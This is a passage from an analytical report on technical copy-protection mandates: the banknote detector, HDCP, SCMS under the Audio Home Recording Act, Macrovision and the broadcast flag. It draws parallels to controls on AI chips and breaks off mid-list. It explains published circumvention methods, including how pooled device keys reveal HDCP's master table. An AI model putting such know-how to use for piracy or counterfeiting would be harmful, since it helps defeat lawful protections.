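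### What the central banks pay

The central banks pay for the system themselves. Their contract supplied 41 percent of Digimarc's revenue in 2025, according to the company's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Digimarc (2026) reported total revenue of $33.9 million in its yearly results, so the central banks paid about $14 million. They had budgeted $1.8 million more for the work in 2024. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *About CBCDG* lists 36 members, so the average cost is less than $400,000 each. Members probably pay unequal shares, since SSG-2 agreed in 1998 to divide its costs according to the size of each country's economy.

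The payments have lasted much longer than a typical product. Digimarc has worked for the central banks for nearly 30 years, and its present contract runs until the end of 2029. That contract is with the Bank for International Settlements, the central banks' own bank, according to Digimarc's *Amendment to Counterfeit Deterrence System Development and License Agreement*. A government that copied this arrangement would have to budget for maintenance as well as development, because somebody has to keep the detector working in each new generation of products.

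It might also find the supplier hard to replace. The designers of the euro note had agreed not to use any feature that only one company could supply. In 1998, SSG-2's members noticed that Digimarc's watermark might break this principle because, unlike the common marks, it relied partly on technology that Digimarc already owned. They decided to settle ownership in the final contract, and whatever they agreed, Digimarc still has the work.

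### Lawful pictures of banknotes

Some artists and graphic designers objected when they learned about the detector in 2004, because they used pictures of money lawfully. Many countries allow some reproductions of banknotes, for instance in advertising or illustration. A detector examines only the image, not its intended use, so it stops designers as well as forgers.

The CBCDG answered that central banks would supply approved images wherever the technology prevented users from making their own. This helped designers, but they now had to obtain a file from an official source and accept its conditions, whereas previously they had only needed to obey the law on reproductions.

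To reassure people about privacy, the group also states that the detector cannot track how anyone uses a computer. It says independent tests confirmed this but doesn't name the testers. The claim is plausible because a detector can recognise a banknote without identifying the machine's owner. That makes detectors less useful for surveillance than tracking dots.

Detection has spread from copiers to editing software, scanners and home inkjet printers. This expansion was intended. Fraud Intelligence reported at the outset that the central banks were considering all reprographic devices. In 1998 SSG-2 heard a more ambitious suggestion, that the watermark could be used to interfere with internet searches. The CBCDG's public descriptions of the system don't mention any such function.

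### Open-source editors and old software

The simplest way to avoid the detector is to use software that doesn't contain it. Banknote News' *Recommended reading*, a post on a collectors' site, recommends older scanners and editing programs for this reason. Old versions of Photoshop stay on people's computers after a new one is released, and an old editor works well enough on a scanned banknote.

Open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change, is a more lasting gap. GIMP, a free alternative to Photoshop, uses the GPL, a licence that requires developers to publish their source code. Murdoch and Laurie pointed out that such a program can't include a secret component. Publishing the component wouldn't help, since a counterfeiter could delete it and rebuild the editor. They added that this gap might not matter if the aim was only to stop casual counterfeiting.

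The journalist Declan McCullagh (2004) argued in *Eurocrats order software to include do-not-copy-currency feature* that the proposed EU law assumed that users could not modify their software and that its suppliers were subject to European law. He thought neither was likely to be true of the image editor GIMP, whose development seemed to be coordinated by students in Berkeley who might not care what a European government demanded.

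A broadly worded law would raise another problem, because it could cover general-purpose tools that people can also use to manipulate images. Murdoch and Laurie asked whether Perl, a programming language, or the core of the Linux operating system would need the detector too. Exempting these tools would leave an obvious way around the law, but otherwise it would require a banknote check in software that has almost nothing to do with images.

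Checking at several points helps because counterfeiters who use GIMP still have to scan the original and print the copy, and they may encounter the detector at either stage. But Hewlett-Packard put its check in the printer driver, the program a computer uses to control the printer, and an owner may be able to install another driver. Murdoch also thought it would be comparatively easy to alter Photoshop to skip the check.

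Foreign suppliers are harder to assess. The CBCDG's members are mostly European, and its list does not include the central banks of China, India, Russia or Brazil. Companies in those countries may still include the detector, particularly if they export to Europe or the United States, but the confidentiality agreements make this hard to check.

### Whether detection reduced counterfeiting

There are far fewer counterfeit euros per genuine note than when Photoshop CS appeared. The older figures below come from *554 000 counterfeit euro banknotes found in 2024* (2025), a report in the Luxembourg magazine Delano, and the latest come from the European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026).

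| Year | Counterfeits found per million genuine notes |
|---|---|
| 2003–2008 | 51 to 62 |
| 2009 | 64 |
| 2021 | 12 |
| 2024 | 18 |
| 2025 | 14 |

The timing makes it hard to credit the detector with reducing the rate, which did not fall in the first years after the software spread and peaked in 2009. The detector may have prevented a larger rise, since good scanners and printers were becoming cheaper, but this can't be tested without a comparable currency that lacked protection.

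Much of the later fall in the counterfeiting rate comes from the growth in genuine notes. A Reuters report in Business Recorder gives about 307,000 counterfeits for the first half of 2004, when some 9 billion euro notes were in circulation. If the second half was similar, the year's total was about 614,000. In 2025 the total was 444,000, and the published rate implies around 32 billion genuine notes. On these figures, counterfeits fell by a little over a quarter, while genuine notes increased to about three and a half times their 2004 number.

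Even that smaller fall has other possible causes. The ECB began introducing a second series of euro notes with better security features in 2013, and counterfeiting was exceptionally low after the covid-19 pandemic. The same problem affects the American evidence. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Advanced Counterfeit Deterrence* page describes students and pranksters who printed money on inexpensive inkjets, the people a detector is most likely to stop. But the Treasury began issuing redesigned notes in 2003, the same year Photoshop gained its detector.

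This overlap is hard to avoid because a detector can only recognise a note that carries the right marks, and a central bank adds them when it redesigns the note. The redesign usually brings other features that make home-printed copies easier to spot, so fewer people try to pass them, even if their software doesn't block copying.

The ECB's release for 2025 doesn't separate home-printed notes from those made on a press, which would help in judging the detector's effect. It reports that most counterfeits have no security features or only very poor imitations, so crude forgery continues. People who can't make a convincing note may also be able to buy one. The European Central Bank (2025) warned in a legal opinion that high-quality counterfeits, and separate security features for making them, are increasingly available online. At most, the evidence suggests that the detector makes casual copying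 less convenient. No published estimate of how many forged notes it prevents stands up to these objections.

### The same idea for 3D printers

Bills in US state legislatures in 2025 and 2026 would apply the same approach to guns by requiring 3D printers to refuse files for firearm parts. A 3D printer builds an object in layers, usually of plastic, from a digital file.

Detecting gun parts would be much harder than detecting banknotes, as Photoshop does. Central banks can put a watermark in every note because they design the notes, but people who publish gun designs have no reason to mark their files. The printer would have to recognise a forbidden part from its shape or compare the file with a list of known designs. A list would miss slightly altered designs. Recognising shapes would risk false alarms, because many gun parts are tubes, blocks and levers that resemble parts of harmless machines.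 A user could also print a part in pieces and join them afterwards.

The 3D printing industry is also less suited to a manufacturer mandate. Central banks could reach the copier makers through one Japanese association, but many companies make 3D printers, and hobbyists can assemble them from ordinary components. Much of the software that runs 3D printers is open source, so an owner could often remove the control by installing another version. Open-source software was a smaller gap in the banknote system, which missed GIMP but covered the best-known commercial products.

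## HDCP: copy protection enforced by licence

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video as it travels from a player to a screen. Intel developed it, and an Intel subsidiary, Digital Content Protection, supplies the secret keys that devices need to use it. Manufacturers included HDCP without any law requiring it, because a television without the keys can't show protected films at full quality.

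### Why makers sign

A film on a disc or from a streaming service stays encrypted until the player decodes it. If the player then sent unencrypted video down the cable, anyone could connect a recorder in place of the screen and make a perfect copy. HDCP is meant to prevent this. According to CITP's *Making and Breaking HDCP Handshakes* (2006), a post from a technology policy centre at Princeton University, a player requires a handshake before it sends its highest-resolution video. In the handshake, the two devices check that they are both authorised and compute a shared secret key.

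Studios create the demand for HDCP through their contracts. Law Insider's *Digital Outputs Sample Clauses*, a collection of contract language, includes terms that forbid a device to send out decrypted video digitally unless HDCP or a similar system protects it. A service that wants the films has to accept such terms, so it needs players that use HDCP. Those players don't send the video to screens that lack HDCP, so the studio never has to negotiate with the screen's maker.

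A television maker that left HDCP out would break no law, but its customers' films wouldn't play properly. Its only risk was returned televisions, while copier makers in the 1990s faced a possible import ban. The commercial pressure also grew by itself, since each new player with HDCP made a screen without it less useful.

### What the licence requires

An HDCP licence is cheap. Under Digital Content Protection's *HDCP License Agreement* (2024), a manufacturer pays $15,000 a year, plus $3,000 for 10,000 sets of keys or $15,000 for a million. A firm that sells a million televisions a year, each with one set of keys, therefore pays about three cents per television.

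In return, the maker accepts two sets of rules. The compliance rules cover what a product may do with protected video. A screen may not send the decrypted pictures out through an analogue connector or copy the video, except to hold it in memory briefly for functions such as picture-in-picture or freezing a frame. A device that passes video on, such as an amplifier between the player and the television, generally has to encrypt it again with HDCP first. Every device must have its own set of keys, even if it is the same model as another.

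The robustness rules set out how hard it must be for an owner to defeat the protection. A product may not let anyone turn HDCP off with a switch, through a service menu or by cutting a wire. Its protection must withstand common tools, such as screwdrivers and soldering irons, and cheap specialist ones, such as debuggers. Professional equipment, such as a system for taking chips apart, may be able to defeat the protection, but "only with difficulty". A product can therefore comply even if a well-equipped laboratory could break it.

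The standard also changes over time. If a maker learns of a development that would make its design fail the rules, it has 18 months to stop distributing that design. It doesn't have to recall units people already own, so televisions with a newly discovered weakness can stay in homes for as long as they last.

### Who checks, and what a breach costs

Makers mostly test their own products. The licensor provides a checklist with questions such as whether a simple text search of the software turns up any keys. For software, the engineer is also supposed to alter a random byte of the program and confirm that it stops working.

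Outside inspection is weak. A studio that suspects a product can ask for an independent expert to examine its design, at the studio's expense. But the maker may refuse, and nobody may treat the refusal as evidence against it. Any report the expert writes is confidential. Digital Content Protection can buy products in shops and ask for their service manuals, but the agreement doesn't permit it to decompile their software. So although an outsider can easily confirm that a television has HDCP by connecting a player, it's hard to find out whether the television meets the robustness rules.

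The penalties are much larger than the fees. A maker that materially breaks the compliance or robustness rules owes its profits on the affected products, subject to a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $8 million. A material breach of confidentiality costs a flat $1 million. A breach is material only if it causes or would probably cause commercially significant harm, or if it threatens the security of HDCP.

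Studios that have signed an agreement with the licensor can also ask a court to stop sales of a non-compliant product. A large television maker could absorb an $8 million penalty, but a ban on selling its main model would be much more serious.

The licensor takes on almost no risk. Its total liability to a maker can't exceed the annual fee the maker paid, and it expressly declines to promise that HDCP is immune to hacking.

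### How two devices agree on a key

Version 1 of HDCP used an unusual method to create the shared key. *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, which Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues presented at a workshop in November 2001, described the method and showed how to break it.

Each device has a public 40-bit identifier with exactly twenty ones, and forty secret numbers, each 56 bits long. When a player and a screen connect, they exchange identifiers. The player adds up its own secret numbers at the positions where the screen's identifier has a one, and the screen does the same with the player's identifier. Both keep only the last 56 bits of the sum. The licensor has chosen the secret numbers so that the two results always match. This result is the shared key, and neither device sends it over the cable.

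To check that the sums match, the player sends the screen a random number. The screen combines the number with its sum in a way that is hard to reverse and sends back a 16-bit result. The player does the same calculation with its own sum and compares the results.

A smaller version with four positions instead of forty shows why the sums agree. Suppose the licensor keeps this master table secret:

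| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 7 | 12 | 31 | 5 |
| Row 2 | 12 | 20 | 8 | 44 |
| Row 3 | 31 | 8 | 15 | 26 |
| Row 4 | 5 | 44 | 26 | 9 |

The table is symmetric, so row 1 contains the same numbers as column 1, and so on. Each identifier has two ones. The licensor makes a device's secret numbers by adding the two rows that match the positions of those ones. The player below has ones in positions 1 and 2, so it gets the sum of rows 1 and 2.

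| Device | Public identifier | Secret numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Player | 1100 | 19, 32, 39, 49 |
| Screen A | 1010 | 38, 20, 46, 31 |
| Screen B | 1001 | 12, 56, 57, 14 |
| Screen C | 0110 | 43, 28, 23, 70 |

When the player connects to screen A, it reads ones in positions 1 and 3, so it adds its first and third numbers to get 19 + 39 = 58. Screen A reads ones in positions 1 and 2, so it adds its first and second numbers to get 38 + 20 = 58. The totals match because both devices add the same four entries of the master table (7, 31, 12 and 8) in a different order.

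### How forty devices reveal the master table

The method uses only addition, so it is linear. If someone adds or subtracts the identifiers of several devices, adding or subtracting those devices' secret numbers in the same way gives the secret numbers for the resulting identifier.

Suppose an attacker has extracted the secret numbers from the player, screen B and screen C. Adding the identifiers of the two screens and subtracting the player's gives 0011, a valid identifier that none of these devices has. Doing the same with the secret numbers gives 36, 52, 41 and 35, the numbers the licensor would have issued for 0011. A forged device that uses them can connect to screen A, and both will calculate 77.

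With screen A's numbers as well, the attacker can recover the whole table and so have everything the licensor has. Adding the player's numbers to screen A's and subtracting screen C's gives 14, 24, 62 and 10, which is twice row 1. Halving these gives row 1, and subtracting row 1 from the numbers of the player, screen A and screen B gives rows 2, 3 and 4.

The real system has 40 positions, so the attack needs the keys of about 40 devices. It may need a few more, because some sets of 40 identifiers overlap too much. Crosby and colleagues generated random sets and found that 40 identifiers were enough 30 percent of the time, 44 were enough 94 percent of the time, and 50 were nearly always enough. Since identifiers are public, an attacker can check that a set will work before opening any devices. The final calculation takes a few seconds on a desktop computer.

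They also proved that the licensor couldn't have avoided the problem by choosing the secret numbers differently, because any secret numbers that make the two sums always match must follow a linear pattern of this kind.

An attacker could get the keys by taking devices apart, reverse-engineering video software, or simply buying them. In 2001 a licensee could buy 10,000 key pairs for $16,000, and the attack needs only 40. Any maker that ordered a batch could have worked out the master secret, so protecting it depended on the makers' honesty as well as their engineering. The 2024 agreement forbids licensees to analyse the system's confidential parts cryptographically, but this deters only firms with something to lose.

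The weakness came from an attempt to save money. HDCP's designers told the researchers that the circuit had to fit into fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the basic elements of a chip, which was too few for conventional encryption. The researchers estimated that a secure design was possible in under 30,000 gates. Rolf Blom, who had published a very similar scheme in the 1980s, already knew that users who pooled their keys could break it.

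### The law against circumvention

The licence binds only the companies that sign it. Others are still subject to section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). It prohibits people from circumventing technology that controls access to copyrighted works, and from selling products designed mainly for that purpose. It doesn't require manufacturers to include HDCP in their products, although it does impose a separate copy-control requirement on makers of analogue video recorders.

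The DMCA affected researchers before it had much chance to affect pirates. The Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson told IT World Canada (2001) that an experienced person could recover the HDCP master key in about two weeks, but he refused to publish his method because he feared being prosecuted or sued in the United States. Scott Crosby did publish, but he added a personal statement that he didn't expect to analyse any more such schemes unless the DMCA changed.

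Ferguson's silence did not protect HDCP, because Crosby's group published that year and another researcher, Keith Irwin, independently found the same attack. But it shows a drawback of backing a technical control with this kind of law. The licensor needs to hear about flaws while it can still change the design, and the people best able to find them may decide that the legal risk is too great.

CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006) found no sign that the Crosby paper's warning, published five years earlier, had changed Hollywood's plans to rely on HDCP.

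### The master key becomes public

In September 2010 somebody published the master key for HDCP version 1. *Reposted* (2012), a blog post about HDCP's cryptography, calls it a leak, but someone without inside access could have computed the same key from the keys of forty or fifty devices. The master key is a table of forty rows of forty 56-bit numbers, only about 11 kilobytes, so nobody could realistically suppress it once it was online.

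Anyone who has the table can generate working keys for a new device. They can also eavesdrop on two genuine devices, because they can work out the shared key from the public identifiers that pass over the cable. In the small example, an eavesdropper who sees 1100 and 1010 can look up the four entries and add them to get 58.

HDCP's designers had planned for stolen keys, but not for the loss of the master secret. When a device's keys are stolen, the licensor can revoke them by adding the device's identifier to a list that studios distribute with their films. A player that receives the list can then refuse to send protected video to any device with that identifier.

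Revocation can work if pirates have copied the keys of one television, but it fails once they have the master table. About 138 billion identifiers have exactly twenty ones, so a pirate device can switch to a new identifier whenever the licensor revokes its current one. The licensor can't block them all without also blocking every genuine screen.

Crosby and colleagues had described an even simpler trick in 2001. The protocol didn't require a player to check that the screen's identifier differed from its own, so a pirate screen could repeat the player's identifier back to it and compute the matching keys on the spot. No list could block that screen without including the player's own identifier. The trick works only if the licensor uses the same master table for players and screens.

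The licence also restricts revocation. Under the 2024 agreement, the licensor may revoke a key if somebody has cloned, stolen or exposed it, or if a court or another competent authority requires the revocation. It may not revoke a whole model just because the model breaks the rules, or because outsiders have compromised HDCP in general. The maker normally gets 15 business days' notice and can take the dispute to an arbitrator in Portland, Oregon, though a court can allow an urgent revocation in the meantime.

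These limits protect people who bought a television in good faith from losing the use of it through someone else's fault, but the protection is incomplete. If a court allows a revocation that the arbitrator later finds unjustified, the licensor must either reverse it or pay compensation of at most $25 per device. Its total liability can't exceed the maker's annual fee, so a $15,000 fee would cover only 600 televisions at $25 each.

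Replacing the master table wouldn't have helped existing customers, because a new player with keys from the new table couldn't agree on a shared key with an old screen. The licence agreement also requires any changes to HDCP to keep older and newer products compatible. Repairing HDCP therefore needed a different protocol, which makers would have to support alongside the old one for years.

### What version 2 changed

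HDCP 2.x, which the licence covers in an addendum, replaces the sums with RSA, a standard form of public-key encryption. Each screen has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to it, and the private key needed to decrypt them. A certificate signed by the licensor ties the screen's identifier to its public key. The player checks the signature, chooses a random 128-bit key, encrypts it with the screen's public key and sends it to the screen. A pirate who has copied only the certificate can't decrypt the random key without the private key.

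Someone who extracts the private keys of forty screens can no longer use them to work out any others. To create a new identity, a pirate would need the licensor's signing key. Revocation becomes useful again, since a pirate whose keys are on the revocation list has to break open another device.

Signing the old identifiers would not have achieved this. Crosby and colleagues rejected that repair because the secret numbers paired with the identifiers would still have been linearly related, and an attacker could still have eavesdropped and cloned existing devices.

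Version 2 still relies on one shared secret, a number called the global constant, which the licensor gives to every licensed maker. The constant is a smaller risk than the old master table, because a pirate who has it still needs a screen's private key to impersonate that screen. But the licensor would find the constant hard to replace, for the same reason it couldn't replace the table.

The robustness rules also became stricter. The most sensitive functions must rely on protection built into the hardware, and must withstand professional software tools, not just cheap ones. The rules still allow protection that professional hardware tools can defeat with difficulty. That may be reasonable for a television, since few owners have access to a chip laboratory, but it would be a weak standard for AI chips, given how much smugglers can afford to spend.

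Version 2 also checks that the screen is near the player by timing a message's round trip between them. This would hardly matter on a short cable, but makers also wanted to send protected video over wireless and network links. Without the check, a player could send that video to a screen in another country. The agreement lists eight wireless and network technologies that the licensor approved between 2007 and 2009.

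The player sends a random number and starts a timer. The screen must combine the number with a secret that the two devices have just agreed on, and return the result within a time limit measured in milliseconds. A distant screen fails the check even if its keys are genuine, because the signals take too long to travel. It can't prepare the answer in advance because it doesn't know the random number.

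The check can establish only a maximum distance. A signal can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond allowed for the round trip permits a distance of up to 150 kilometres. In practice, delays in the equipment use up much of the time, but a screen in the next building could still pass. The check also can't stop a nearby device with stolen keys from answering correctly and then forwarding the decrypted film anywhere. The timing checks proposed for AI chips also infer a maximum distance from the response time.

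The new protocol also had errors. *Reposted* examined version 2.1 as an exercise in protocol analysis and told readers at the outset that they would certainly find bugs. But an ordinary bug is easier to fix than the flaw in version 1, if the maker can update the product's software and the devices at both ends of the cable remain compatible.

### Makers still buy version 1 keys

In July 2026, sixteen years after the master key became public, the licensor, Digital Content Protection, was still selling keys for version 1. Its *Licensing* page offered both versions, with no additional licence fee for version 2.

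Makers have good reasons to pay for keys that they could in principle calculate for free. Many homes still contain players and screens that support only version 1, and customers expect a new device to work with them. A maker that generated its own keys would risk its licence and a lawsuit to save a few cents per unit. Makers kept complying after the control had lost most of its technical value because their compliance had never depended on the master key being secret.

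Studios' contracts similarly don't make a service responsible for weaknesses in HDCP. Television licences quoted in Law Insider's *Common use of Digital Outputs Clause in Contracts* require the service to use HDCP and to report certain failures to comply with the output rules, but not to report "third party hacks to HDCP".

The leak mattered most for unlicensed suppliers. Before it, a maker without a licence had to extract keys from someone else's product, and the licensor could revoke them. Afterwards, such a maker could generate unlimited version 1 keys and build an adapter that video sources accept as a screen but that outputs unprotected video. The licensor can't sue the maker for breach of contract, because the maker never signed one. Section 1201 covers sales of such adapters in the United States, but each lawsuit targets one seller, and the master key is available to all of them.

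### Limits on other uses

The licence allows makers to use HDCP's keys and identifiers only for authentication and revocation, not to identify a person or to collect information about a person or a device. The tracking dots never had such a safeguard. Every HDCP device reveals a unique number to whatever it connects to, so without the licence's restriction HDCP could have become a convenient way to track which televisions people own and what they connect to them.

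The system's scope grew. When Crosby's group studied HDCP in 2001, it was an extension to DVI, a connection between computers and monitors. The 2024 agreement also covers HDMI, DisplayPort, wireless links and some kinds of audio. It does not limit the kind of video that a player may encrypt, so a maker could apply HDCP to a customer's home videos, and a licensed screen would then not be allowed to copy them.

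The agreement also allows a device to be revoked if the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, requires it. Crosby and colleagues noted this clause in 2001, so a system that private companies set up to protect films has from early on included a way for a government to cut off particular devices' access to them. The agreement doesn't explain why an intelligence agency might want this power, and the clause isn't evidence that the NSA has ever used it.

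### What HDCP achieved if people still copied films

HDCP on its own could never have stopped film piracy, because after one person copies a film and puts it online, everyone else can download it without encountering HDCP.

The disc or the stream is a more attractive place to make that copy than the cable. The video on the cable has already been decompressed, and a two-hour film in full high definition takes up about 1.1 terabytes in that form. A pirate who records it has to compress it again, which loses some quality. Someone who can break the encryption on the disc or the stream gets a much smaller file, exactly as the studio made it. Much piracy could therefore continue even if HDCP were perfect.

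The licensor does not claim that HDCP stops all copying. The agreement describes HDCP's purpose as allowing people to view films while "inhibiting copying", and its robustness rules concentrate on what an owner can do with affordable tools. By that standard, HDCP succeeds if it prevents most households from copying films by plugging in a recorder, even if a few skilled pirates get around it.

That defence is reasonable but hard to test. Nobody knows how many people would have recorded films from the cable, and many of them may have downloaded the films instead or bought a subscription because it was convenient.

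HDCP had a clearer effect on what manufacturers could sell. A licensed television can't offer a button that records a protected film, and a licensed amplifier can't send it to an unprotected output. These restrictions come from the contract, so companies that want to keep their licence must follow them even if the encryption is broken. This may be why the studios continued to rely on HDCP after 2001. The restrictions also deprived customers of features they could have used lawfully.

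A control like HDCP might work better on AI chips than it did on films, because one pirated film can supply millions of viewers, while a smuggler who unlocks one chip gains the use of only that chip. A control that makes each chip expensive to unlock could therefore be worthwhile even if some smugglers succeed. That advantage disappears if all the chips depend on a common secret, as HDCP version 1 devices did, because whoever obtains the secret can unlock every chip at little extra cost.

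## Copy-protection features required by law

HDCP spread through contracts, but US authorities have also ordered manufacturers to build copy protection into their products. Congress did so for digital music recorders in 1992 and analogue video recorders in 1998, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, did so for digital televisions in 2003. A 2002 Senate bill would have covered nearly every device that plays or copies digital media.

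### The bargain over digital tape

Digital audio tape (DAT) recorders alarmed the record companies in 1987. On ordinary cassettes, each copy of a copy sounds worse than the last, but digital copies lose almost nothing, so people could keep making good copies of copies from one purchased album. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Audio Home Recording Act of 1992* (1992), a report on the bill, the record companies asked the recorder makers to include a circuit that prevented copying. The makers refused, but they chose a sampling rate for DAT that ruled out direct digital copies from compact discs.

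CBS Records then developed Copycode, which cut a small portion out of the music so that recorders would refuse to copy it. Two bills introduced in 1987 would have required recorders to contain such a system. Before going further, Congress had the National Bureau of Standards test Copycode. The Bureau found that it harmed the sound, sometimes failed to stop copying and was easy to circumvent.

Its replacement, the Serial Copy Management System (SCMS), adds a few bits of information to the signal without altering the music. In July 1989 the record companies and the equipment makers announced in Athens that they would ask for laws requiring it. Songwriters and music publishers opposed the resulting American bills for including no royalties, and in July 1990 they sued Sony for contributing to copyright infringement. All the parties reached a new agreement in June 1991, and Congress enacted its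 main terms in October 1992.

The equipment makers gained a good deal from the final law, the U.S. Congress' *Audio Home Recording Act of 1992* (1992). It bars copyright suits over the sale of the recorders or consumers' noncommercial use of them to copy music. In return, the makers had to include SCMS and pay a royalty of 2 percent of the wholesale price, with a minimum of $1 and a usual maximum of $8 per recorder. A company such as Sony could therefore end a lawsuit and enter the American market for a few dollars per recorder.

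Refusing to comply would have been expensive for manufacturers. The Audio Home Recording Act forbids anyone to import, manufacture or distribute a consumer digital audio recorder without the Serial Copy Management System (SCMS) or an accepted alternative. A court can award damages of up to $2,500 for each device and order the destruction of any the violator still has. A firm that sold 10,000 illegal recorders could owe $25 million, about three times the maximum penalty in the HDCP licence.

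The House committee also declined to copy the industry's 37-page technical specification into the statute, because it did not want to hand Congress's policy decisions to private parties. The Act therefore also lets a manufacturer use a system that does the same job as SCMS and works with it, or any system that the Secretary of Commerce certifies as preventing serial copying.

### How the copy bits work

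A digital audio signal carries inaudible data alongside the music, in blocks of 192 bits. SCMS depends mainly on three entries in each block. They appear in an early version of the specification, the *Technical Reference Document for the Digital Audio Tape Recorder Act of 1990* (Waxman, 1990), which a congressman printed in the Congressional Record:

- The C bit shows whether the owner asserts copyright (0) or not (1).
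- The category code, seven bits long, identifies the type of device that is sending the signal.
- The L bit shows whether the source is an original, such as a tape bought in a shop, or already a copy. On most devices 1 means original and 0 means copy, but on compact disc players the meanings are reversed.

A recorder reads these entries before it records. If it accepts the signal, it writes a two-bit code on the new tape. Any machine that later plays the tape uses that code to set its own C and L bits.

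| Source | C bit | L bit | What the recorder does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted compact disc | 0 | 0 (original, on a disc player) | Records, and marks the tape 10, for "copyrighted, not original" |
| The tape made from that disc | 0 | 0 (copy, on a tape player) | Refuses |
| Copyrighted tape bought in a shop | 0 | 1 (original) | Records, and marks the new tape 10 |
| Music with no copyright asserted | 1 | Either | Records, and marks the tape 00, so further copying is possible |

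The first two rows have identical C and L bits, so the recorder can distinguish a disc's signal from a copy's only by the category code.

SCMS limited the generations of copies but not their number. The owner of a disc could make a thousand tapes from it, but a compliant recorder could not make a digital copy of any of those tapes. This protected record companies against long chains of copying among friends and let buyers tape their own albums for the car.

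Owners could bypass SCMS through analogue connections from the start, because an analogue signal has no copy bits. The specification allowed two generations of digital copies from an analogue source, so an owner could play a protected tape through an analogue cable and make two more generations, with a slight loss of quality. The bits were also unencrypted, so a simple circuit between two recorders could change them. The Act bans the sale of devices made primarily for that purpose. It exempts professional recorders from SCMS.

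### The MP3 player that fell outside the definition

Diamond Multimedia's Rio, a product the Act's drafters had not planned for, soon tested the law. The Rio was a cassette-sized player that held about an hour of music in the compressed MP3 format, and its owner loaded songs from a personal computer. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents the big record companies, sued to stop sales because the Rio had no SCMS and Diamond paid no royalties.

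A federal appeals court ruled for Diamond on 15 June 1999 in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (O'Scannlain, 1999). The Act covers a "digital audio recording device", which must be able to copy a "digital musical recording", either directly or from a transmission. A digital musical recording is a physical object that contains only sounds and material incidental to them. A compact disc qualifies, but a computer's hard drive doesn't, because it also holds word processors, databases and other programs. The Rio could copy only from a hard drive and could not record a broadcast, so the court held that it was not a digital audio recording device.

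The Act did not cover computers either. It applied to devices with a recording function designed or marketed primarily for copying music, whereas a computer records all kinds of data. A 1992 Senate report had confirmed that the typical personal computer would not be covered.

The lower court had also refused to stop the Rio, but it had rejected this reading of the Act. It reasoned that if hard drives didn't count, any recorder could escape regulation by passing the music through a computer first. O'Scannlain conceded that this might be true but answered that the Act "seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole". Diamond submitted a sworn statement from a participant in the negotiations, who said the computer industry would have fought the Act if it had covered computers. Diamond had an interest in this testimony, but the Senate report is consistent with it.

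Adding SCMS to the Rio would have achieved nothing. MP3 files generally carried no copy bits, and SCMS treats music without them as an original. A Rio with SCMS would have marked each file as original, letting other recorders copy it without limit. The actual Rio could not pass its files to another device at all, so it allowed less copying than the mandated system did.

Consumer MiniDisc and Digital Compact Cassette recorders also included SCMS, but those formats, like DAT, have disappeared from most homes. The U.S. Code still had the same definition of a recording device in 2024, so the mandate remains in force for machines that few people buy. It never covered the computers and phones that people now use to copy music.

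### One company's signal in video recorders

The second mandate, section 1201(k), is part of the same 1998 law that bans circumvention. It requires analogue video cassette recorders to respond to a copy-control signal that one company, Macrovision, had developed and that film studios were already putting on their tapes.

The signal exploits a circuit called automatic gain control, which measures the strength of the incoming picture and adjusts it to suit the tape. Macrovision added strong pulses to a part of the video signal that televisions don't display. A television shows the film normally, but a recorder's gain control reacts to the pulses as if the picture were too bright and turns the brightness down, so the copy is dim or unstable.

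Most recorders already reacted this way, so compliance required little work. The law mainly stopped makers from removing the reaction from new designs. Makers had 18 months, until April 2000, to make new recorders conform (PolicyRisk's summary of the section also mentions the 18-month period).

Unlike the 1992 Act, which let makers choose an equivalent system, this law named the technology and defined the covered formats and copy controls as the industry understood them at the time, according to PolicyRisk. This made the duty very clear, but only Congress could update it. The duty covered analogue cassette recorders, so it did not apply to the hard-disk digital recorders that viewers later switched to.

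Congress also limited how studios and broadcasters may use the signal. They may use it to stop people copying a film sold on tape or ordered on pay-per-view, but not to stop them recording ordinary free television. A limit like this guards against gradual expansion, because the companies that benefit from the control can't extend it to new material on their own.

### A bill for every digital device

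On 21 March 2002, Senator Fritz Hollings introduced the *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act* (2002) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would have banned interstate shipment of digital media devices that lacked an approved security technology. Device makers, copyright owners and consumer groups would have had 12 months to agree on a standard, and if they failed, the FCC would have chosen one. The bill would also have made it illegal to remove or alter the technology.

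The bill's main problem was its breadth. *S. 2048*, a summary of the bill hosted by USENIX, an association of computing professionals, warned that the bill would probably outlaw open-source media players and general-purpose computers. Open-source players posed the same problem that GIMP did for the banknote detector, and a general-purpose computer will run whichever player its owner installs.

Opposition to the bill was broad. The law firm Holland & Knight (2002) listed Intel, Gateway, the Business Software Alliance, several other trade groups and EFF among the opponents. Andrew Grove, Intel's chairman, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the bill was "a bigger threat to America's information technologies industry than the recession". Senator Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, said he could not support it, according to MDWiki's *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television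 Promotion Act*. The bill never became law.

Intel opposed the bill but not copy protection itself, having developed HDCP. According to Holland & Knight, the technology companies resented having to solve the studios' problem, and resented even more the prospect of the government imposing a single standard. Under the bill, the FCC could have required Intel to build someone else's design into its products.

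### The broadcast flag

On 4 November 2003, the FCC adopted a narrower mandate to prevent what it called indiscriminate redistribution of television programmes, mainly over the internet. Broadcasters had pressed for it, and Viacom had threatened to stop CBS's high-definition programmes if the agency refused, according to Next TV's *Court Won't Salute FCC's Broadcast Flag*. Three of the five commissioners approved the order, and the other two approved part of it and dissented from the rest (FCC, 2003).

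The flag, which engineers call the redistribution control descriptor, is a short entry in the data that accompanies a digital broadcast. According to *HDTV & Broadcast Flags*, a technical article, each such entry has a tag, a length and a block of data, and the presence of this one signals that a receiver should restrict where it forwards the programme. Broadcasters could choose whether to include it.

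The flag did not encrypt the broadcast. It worked only if every receiver obeyed it, so the FCC required equipment with a digital tuner, made from 1 July 2005 onwards, to do three things:

1. Check the incoming broadcast for the flag.
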